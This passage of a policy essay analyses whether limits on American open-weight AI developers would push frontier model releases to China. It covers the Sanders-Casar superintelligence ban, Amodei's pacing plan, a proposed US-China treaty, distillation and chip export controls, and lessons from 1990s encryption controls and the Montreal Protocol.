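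Any limit on Western open developers would have to come mostly from the American government, since most of the West's leading laboratories are American. That government now wants them to release more open models. The June order against Anthropic's models shows that it will still restrict AI when it sees a security threat. But a ban on releasing strong open models would contradict the administration's own published policy, and American companies could argue against it by pointing to how quickly developers left Llama.

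## Whether limits on Western developers alone would move frontier release to China

The Trump administration wants more open American models, but some members of Congress and the head of one leading laboratory want legal limits on what American developers may build. Critics say Chinese developers would continue regardless. The strongest open models are already Chinese, so a rule that only stopped Western companies from publishing weights would have little effect on the best open models available. A rule that slowed American laboratories could matter more, because Chinese developers learn from those laboratories.

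### Two American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

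The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, notes that the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that American laboratories already sell. This capability prohibition is much broader than anything in China's draft export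 list.

Because the bill would ban possession, an American company that downloaded an open-weight Chinese model with one of the listed traits would apparently break the law. The Chinese laboratory that built the model would face little legal risk if it had no staff or property in the United States. The bill could therefore drive strong Chinese models out of American businesses without stopping anyone in China from publishing them.

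Sanders and Casar rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to deal with foreign developers. The new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

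The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and thinks some Republicans might support it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow American developers without stopping them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five elements of the law that Amodei's essay proposes. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Government agencies or licensed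 testers would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A "speed limit" might make a company wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The power to block models would work like a capability prohibition that officials applied one model at a time. Amodei writes of blocking "commercial model releases", which leaves unclear whether giving away weights would count. If the law left out free releases, a company could publish a model it was not allowed to sell.

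Amodei's plan treats China as both a partner and a competitor. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), put global coordination last of three steps and stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance. To address the worry that China would catch up, his November essay proposes that the United States keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, block remote use of data centres, protect model weights and trade secrets, and crack down on distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei endorses three bills, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. The AI OVERWATCH Act (*Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*) would require a licence to export certain chips and has Senate cosponsors from both parties.

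Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with Amodei that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially from every restriction on the list, which is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

Both American proposals would start with domestic limits, in the hope of agreement abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would instead start with a treaty. The draft depends on a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Under Article I, each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders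 from doing so. Members would also give up activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

Under the draft, members would have to help with, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to dissuade and prevent development in countries that have not joined. Only members could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Environmental treaties have used trade penalties against non-members, but this restriction would go further by denying non-members the equipment itself.

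Under this treaty, an American laboratory's work could not simply move to China, because China would have accepted the same limit. Another country might try to continue it, but would need advanced chips, and the treaty's members would control most of the supply.

Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will to make such an agreement does not yet exist. Representative Ro Khanna, quoted in Roll Call, wants a far more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", but even that would go beyond what the two governments have announced. Sanders and Casar's bill and Amodei's plan at least need only one government to act.

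### One release supplies the world

As soon as Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, objected that it would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Some supporters of strong regulation have a similar worry. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues for an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, even for several years, but rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

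The objection is particularly strong for open models. A Chinese laboratory that has published a model needs to do nothing more to serve an American rival's former users, because they can download the same file as everyone else. A foreign car maker, by contrast, would have to hire workers and build more cars to replace the output of a closed American factory.

A simple calculation shows why removing some developers may not help much. Suppose that *n* developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and that each does so independently with probability *p*. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

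The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody knows *p* for a real laboratory.

| Situation | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, each with *p* = 0.3 | 97% |
| Five developers, each with *p* = 0.3 | 83% |
| The same five, if Beijing makes one decision for all and permits release half the time | 42% |
| The same five, if Beijing decides on each separately and permits half | 56% |

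A rule that stopped five of the ten developers would halve the expected number of releases, from 3 to 1.5. But it would lower the chance of at least one release by only 14 percentage points, and for someone worried about misuse, the first release matters far more than the second.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group in which any member can take some action alone, and each judges, honestly but imperfectly, whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, it still happens whenever one member mistakenly thinks it good. That becomes more likely as the group grows, even if nobody in it is reckless. The paper recommends that members defer to the group in such cases instead of acting on their own judgement.

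Amodei makes much the same point when he argues that American safety rules should be mandatory. He says voluntary measures are not enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company". That reasoning applies equally to a company outside the United States.

Beijing's power to stop releases through export law changes the calculation more than removing five developers does. Banning a whole class of models would cover all five developers with a single decision, whereas licensing each model separately would give officials a chance to approve a dangerous one by mistake with every application.

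### Whether developers decide independently

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, which is probably wrong. They read the same research, see the same accidents and watch one another closely. In the extreme case, where all developers always make the same decision, the chance of a release would be 30 per cent whether there were ten of them, five or one. Real laboratories fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. A frightening accident with an open model might make all of them more cautious at once, which would lower the chance of a release more than a law that bound half of them.

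The assumption also obscures the difference between displacement and releases that would have happened anyway. In the table, the five remaining developers are no more likely to publish after the other five stop. Strictly, displacement would mean that American withdrawal made Chinese companies more willing to publish. If their *p* rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of at least one release would be 92 per cent instead of 83. If it fell to 0.2 because they no longer had American open models to compete with, the chance would be 67 per cent.

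Some evidence suggests that American dominance makes Chinese developers more committed to openness. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality, but he keeps working on AI because other companies' models would develop "all the same" if he stopped. He thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

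Liu wrote on a personal blog and does not decide what DeepSeek publishes. But his reasoning suggests that different limits could have opposite effects. If an American law reserved the strongest models for approved customers, it would confirm his suspicion and strengthen his case for publishing. If the law stopped American laboratories from building such models at all, he would have less reason to fear that Anthropic would control the best AI. He might also have less reason to race, though he would still have Chinese competitors.

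Chinese laboratories were already publishing strong models before Meta's retreat, so a Western ban on open release would mainly remove the Western alternatives rather than move release to China.

### What Chinese developers take from American ones

Supporters of a one-sided limit can reply that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might too, and their open models would then reach dangerous abilities later.

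The most disputed form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch, and it doesn't require the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

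Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks two months before the advisory. An unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is indeed common, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

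Neither side's account establishes how fast Chinese models would improve without American ones to learn from. The US government wants support for restrictions, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much Chinese developers gain from American models, while people close to the companies have a reason to play it down. But Chinese developers do have much less computing power, and they have to make up for that disadvantage somehow.

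Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei chips, and the American one is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate covers only these two sites, so it does not show how China's total computing power compares with America's.

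Huawei's chips are still becoming more useful. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Answering customers' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model, so this does not show that DeepSeek could train its next frontier model without Nvidia. But using Huawei chips to answer those questions frees other chips for training.

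Chinese laboratories have partly overcome the shortage by designing more efficient models, as DeepSeek did with V3. They have also read American research and tested their work against American products. A one-sided limit would remove only some of this help. If Congress banned only the publication of American weights, Chinese companies could still buy access to the closed models and distil them. If it banned the building of more capable models, Chinese developers would eventually have no stronger American model to copy, but they could keep learning from existing ones and would still have their own engineering skill.

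### How much time a one-sided limit could buy

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A few months later, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The first gap is probably smaller partly because it includes American open models such as Llama, which were once closer to the frontier.

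These averages may be out of date. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. If Chinese laboratories have not sped up as much, they are falling further behind. The general scores from autumn 2026 show a wide gap but do not measure it in months.

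The lag can also differ between abilities. Kimi K3, for example, was still far behind at the most serious stage of the British and American hacking tests. So the average lag across many subjects could poorly predict how soon an open model will have a particular dangerous skill.

Suppose Chinese laboratories trail American ones by seven months, and an American laboratory would reach some dangerous capability in January. A Chinese laboratory would reach it in August and publish the weights immediately. Now suppose Congress bars American developers from building such a system, while Chinese developers continue at the same speed.

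| | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory has the ability | January | August |
| Anyone can download it | August | August |
| American defenders' head start | Seven months | None |

The limit delays the ability's first appearance by the full seven months. This is valuable if the main danger is developers losing control of the system, because that could happen inside the first laboratory to build it. But the limit does not delay when criminals can download a model with the ability, since they would get it from the Chinese laboratory in August either way.

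The limit could make misuse worse, because American companies would lose the seven months they would otherwise have to find and repair weaknesses with the new system before attackers had anything similar. They would instead first get the capability from a Chinese model that attackers could download the same day. A law could reduce this problem by letting a few supervised laboratories build such systems for defence, but it would then delay the danger of losing control of AI by less than the full seven months.

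A limit on American developers alone achieves more if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose that, without American models to learn from, the Chinese laboratory needed 14 months instead of seven. The limit would then delay the capability's first appearance by 14 months and its open release by seven. This extra delay is the strongest argument for acting alone, but its size depends on how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models and from other American work, which is unresolved.

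A one-sided limit would also gain no time in some cases. If a Chinese developer already has the capability, or reaches it at the same time as American developers, there is no lag to use. If it has already published the weights, an American law comes too late to limit that capability in any country. A ban on American open releases alone would also gain no time when Chinese companies were going to publish first, as they now usually do with the strongest open models.

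Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make their systems safer. A seven-month lag would not provide that much time. This explains why he combines slower American development, which would use up part of the American lead, with measures against China meant to lengthen it.

Anthropic has tried a small version of this on its own. It delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work (making models behave as intended), and it waits 14 days before using a new model for research aimed at improving later ones. A delay of about two months is shorter than a seven-month lead, but an open-ended pause like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill would probably outlast that lead.

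### Where export controls can still act

Both American proposals use export controls to try to keep the lag from shrinking. Khawam argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open models after developers have lost control of the weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The qualification is essential because export controls cannot recall weights that have already been published.

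American export rules, like China's draft, generally exempt technology that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of very powerful closed models, but not published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

Controls on chips are more promising. A Chinese laboratory needs thousands of chips for months to train its next frontier model, and they are physical goods made in a small number of factories. Controls can also cover chipmaking machines and foreign data centres that rent out chips. These controls apply before there are any weights to publish, so they affect the next model but not those already released.

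Chip controls have a weaker effect on models already in circulation. They limit how many people a Chinese company can serve, but they would do less to stop a few determined attackers. A criminal group could run a model on machines in a country where the chips are freely available, and smaller models need very little hardware.

Limits could also target access to closed American models, which Chinese developers need in order to distil them. Such limits can be too broad, as when the June order against Anthropic also cut off American customers, whom it was not meant to affect. Watching for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of linked accounts asking systematic questions, would do less damage. But it would miss some distillation, because a careful company can spread its questions among many accounts or buy answers from intermediaries.

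Khawam's general claim is therefore sound if "reduce the risks" means delaying the next dangerous open model. In the earlier example, the controls might lengthen the lag from seven months to nine or twelve, which would keep an American limit effective for longer. Chinese developers will try to shorten the lag again with Huawei's chips and more efficient training methods.

The same controls make a joint limit harder to negotiate, and Amodei's plan would tighten them while asking Beijing to cooperate on safety. If Washington offered to relax the controls in return for a verified ban on building dangerous systems, it would give up the means of lengthening its lead before knowing whether China would comply. If Washington refused to discuss the controls, Beijing would have little reason to sign.

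## Limits that bound only some countries: encryption and ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments have tried to limit technologies that other countries could also supply. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Foreign companies sold it anyway, and the US government dropped most of the limits in 2000. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also began without some large countries, including China. Its members refused to trade in those chemicals with non-members and helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

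### The 40-bit limit

American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. According to *Export Controls* (1996), a National Research Council study by outside experts, officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes intercepted messages harder to read, and to know what companies were building.

In 1992 the US government agreed with software publishers to make it easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they planned to add "recovery features", according to the Federalist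 Society's *Encryption Technology*. These features would let the authorities obtain the keys.

Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, but the export limits also weakened the products they used. Netscape offered its web browser as a free download and as a boxed copy. Foreigners could get the download, so Netscape gave it weak encryption and put strong encryption only in the boxed copy. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient.

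Export law was awkward to apply to public downloads. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a website could offer encryption software if only people in the United States and Canada could reach the file, or if the file's name changed every few minutes and a notice beside the current name restricted it to those countries. A company posting model weights today would have the same difficulty.

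### Publishing source code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code (the human-readable instructions programmers write) and a paper explaining it. US export rules stopped him, and he sued. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions violated his right to free speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas. The court added that not all software is expression, as summarised in Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

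The court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the judges sent the case back to a lower court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. An American developer could still use Bernstein's argument against a ban on publishing weights, but it would be harder to make because people can't read a model's weights and learn from them as they can with source code.

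Other governments had mostly not restricted published software. In 1996 the United States and 30 other countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate export controls on weapons and on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) explains that the arrangement exempted mass-market encryption software and software in the public domain. The United States, Australia, France, New Zealand and Russia controlled both anyway. In December 1998 the members added a 64-bit limit to the mass-market exemption. They dropped the limit two years later, and they never removed the public-domain exemption.

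Wassenaar therefore did little to stop displacement. It left each government to write its own law, exempted software that anyone could copy, and did not include Israel, the home of Check Point, then the world's leading seller of firewalls.

The United States moved close to the others' position on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to foreign individuals and businesses, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post free source code online without a review if they sent the government the web address or a copy. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained illegal, but posting code for everyone did not break the law merely because someone in Iran might download it. China's draft rules of October 2026 would treat open models similarly, with a filing before release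 and few controls afterwards.

Foreign competition influenced the change. The Bureau noted that companies feared the European Union would free its own exporters from controls, and it promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage.

### Counting foreign encryption products

The best-known evidence on displacement is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999). They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, starting from an earlier survey that had listed 656 in December 1997. They spent about three weeks appealing for information on internet mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. Germany's total rose from 76 to 104 and Japan's from 6 to 18.

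The survey counted products rather than users, so a little-known program counted as much as a market leader. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm strong encryption in only 167 of the 805 products, although they believed foreign products were about as good as American ones on average. Some of the increase may also come from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six when the team discovered a company founded in 1996. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the limits, paid for part of the work.

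*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey 17 years later. It overstates the earlier findings when it says they showed that the export limits did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world and put American companies at a disadvantage. Hoffman and colleagues could not know how many products foreign companies would have made without the limits, and they recommended further economic research to explain the growth.

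### How much of the growth the limits caused

The limits helped some foreign companies. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to an American government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the limits also cost American companies sales of other banking software. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that replaced the weak encryption in exported American browsers with 128-bit encryption. In Estonia, Cybernetica advertised that its products had long keys and "no backdoors".

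Some American companies moved encryption work abroad. Sun, RSA and PGP bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could export from countries with looser rules. RSA also agreed to fund Chinese government scientists who were developing new encryption software. These cases are displacement in the strict sense, because the American limits gave the companies a reason to do the work elsewhere.

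But much of the foreign growth had other causes. The internet was expanding quickly, and businesses everywhere needed to protect payments and email. Foreign researchers also already knew the subject well. When the American government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

Foreign developers evidently did not need American export limits to do well. By December 1997, researchers had found 1,619 encryption products worldwide, of which 656 (41 per cent) were foreign. In the 2016 survey, 16 years after the United States relaxed its limits, researchers found 865, of which 546 (63 per cent) were foreign. The surveys used different methods and neither was complete, so the exact change means little.

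Nobody can calculate a rate of displacement from this evidence, because nobody knows how many sales American companies lost because of the limits or how many of those sales went to foreign companies. The National Research Council could not even pin down the size of the affected market, for which plausible figures ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The limits probably explain much of the success of companies like Brokat and some unknown part of the total growth.

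The limits also had some of their intended effect. The committee concluded in 1996 that the limits, along with people's lack of interest in security, had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Ordinary customers wanted encryption built into their browser or office software, and American companies dominated that market. Few foreign companies offered anything comparable. Free encryption programs were available online, but they were less convenient and fewer people used them.

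This success would be hard to repeat with open models. American companies have no comparable hold on the market, because Chinese developers already publish models that do the same jobs. The purpose is also different. An agency that intercepts millions of messages benefits whenever most people leave theirs unencrypted, even if a few experts protect themselves. A limit on dangerous models has to stop the few people with expertise, which is what the encryption limits did worst. Major powers wrote their own encryption, some of which the committee thought was practically unbreakable.

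### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. If some countries had kept making CFCs, their factories could have supplied everyone.

The treaty addressed this danger by restricting trade with non-members. The original text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-members. Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members. The version now in force, also published by UNEP, starts the first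 import ban on 1 January 1990 and extends the bans to more chemicals.

A company that moved its CFC production from a member country to one outside the treaty could no longer have sold its CFCs to members, and each new member would have made its remaining market smaller. A government outside the treaty also had to worry about its refrigerator exports.

The trade ban did not help poor countries pay for new equipment, so in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, financed by industrial countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. The treaty had already allowed those countries ten more years to comply. China had wanted financial help before it would join, and it joined in 1991.

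The timing suggests that the money mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the trade ban. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made the treaty cheaper to obey. People wanted cold food and insulated buildings, and the substitutes could provide both. Similarly, an AI model without knowledge of pathogens would satisfy most customers, but one without hacking ability might not.

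### Illegal emissions from eastern China

The treaty banned production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, in all countries from 2010. Emissions should have kept falling as old foam and equipment slowly leaked the CFC-11 they still held, but they began to rise in 2013.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The team used computer models and weather data to work out where the air had come from. They explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that the emissions came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

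Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The stations outside Asia detected no rise in emissions in their own regions, but the network did not cover the whole world, so nobody could say where the rest of the increase came from.

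The extra CFC-11 probably came from new production, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The measurements could not identify the industry responsible, though campaigners and journalists had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the chemical. The Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants by the time the study appeared. Two years later, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reported that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 7,200 tonnes a year typical before 2013.

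China was a member of the treaty throughout, so the illegal production had not moved to a country outside the rules. Even a treaty that covers every country needs a way to detect violations. Here the scientists did not need to enter China or ask its permission, which matters because Beijing is wary of foreign inspectors. But the study that located the increase came about six years after it began.

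### How model weights compare

An AI model resembles CFCs in some ways while a laboratory is training it, and encryption software once the laboratory has published it.

| | Encryption software | CFCs | Training a frontier model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | The cost of making another tonne | Very high for a developer starting from scratch | Almost nothing, though running them takes hardware |
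| Capable producers | Hundreds of companies, and many individuals | Mostly chemical companies | A small number of laboratories | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Detectability | Poor | Good, but slow | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | The release is public, but later use is not |
| Penalties and payments | Hard to apply | Effective | Possible, mainly through chips | Little effect on existing copies |

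A good programmer in 1995 could write strong encryption from a published description. Training a frontier model is an industrial process that takes thousands of specialised chips as well as know-how. The chips give governments something physical to control, as chemical plants did.

Publication removes that control because all this work produces a file. The National Research Council pointed out that a disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk, and that one copy taken abroad can "serve as the seed for an unlimited number of reproductions". The same is true of weights. Schneier and colleagues describe how TrueCrypt, an open encryption program, survived after its anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. Other people continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

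The boundary between the two stages is not perfectly sharp. A published model lets other developers start with much of the training already done, so each strong open release slightly reduces the industrial resources the next developer needs. More efficient training methods have the same effect, and could eventually let far more organisations train models as capable as today's best than can afford to now.

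Even before a model is published, violations are harder to detect for AI than for CFCs. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but they have no equivalent of an air sample to show what its chips are computing. A centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the site or reliable records from the chips. They would also have to work faster than the atmospheric scientists, who took six years, far longer than the recent gap between American and Chinese models.

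Partial failure also does much more harm with weights. The illegal CFC-11 did damage in proportion to the amount released, and the damage grew more slowly once the factories closed. The treaty could survive a few thousand extra tonnes a year. For AI misuse, the first open release matters most, as the earlier calculation of release probabilities showed, and closing the laboratory afterwards does not remove the model.

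### Trade penalties and payments for AI

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but it would have to cover different goods. Countries that made CFCs outside the Protocol lost CFC sales, whereas a Chinese company that gives its weights away has no such sales to lose. Members could refuse its paid services instead, which would hurt Alibaba's cloud business much more than a small laboratory that sells little abroad.

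They could also copy the ban on products containing CFCs by refusing imports of goods and services built on a forbidden model. This would reduce the commercial reward for publishing the model. Like a European order to withdraw a model, however, it would not affect a criminal who already had the file.

Chips are the more promising target, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would deny them to non-members. The United States already restricts China's access to chips. But while a country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the protocol, the United States has not told China what limit on AI it would have to accept to get the chips. Without such an offer, the controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join an agreement.

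The size of the group also matters. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was a serious threat because its members included most of the world's big markets. If the United States and Europe limited AI without China, the country they most needed to persuade would have a large market, its own chipmaker and the strongest open models. Developing countries would have little reason to side with the United States and Europe, which would be offering them less.

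An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, and the ozone fund could pay that amount. Payments under an AI agreement would have to compensate countries for losing free access to future models, which is hard to price. For countries that only use open models, the closest substitute would be cheap access to hosted models, along with computing power and help adapting weaker open models to local needs. These countries would want a guarantee that no single government could cut off their access.

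Cash would probably matter little to China, which is far richer than it was in 1991 and now leads the world in open models. Access to chips would matter more. Extra time might also help if it let Chinese laboratories keep building until they reached the same limit as American ones. But a delay like the ten years the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries could not cover publishing forbidden models, because a single release would give the model to everyone, whereas ten more years of CFC production did limited extra damage.
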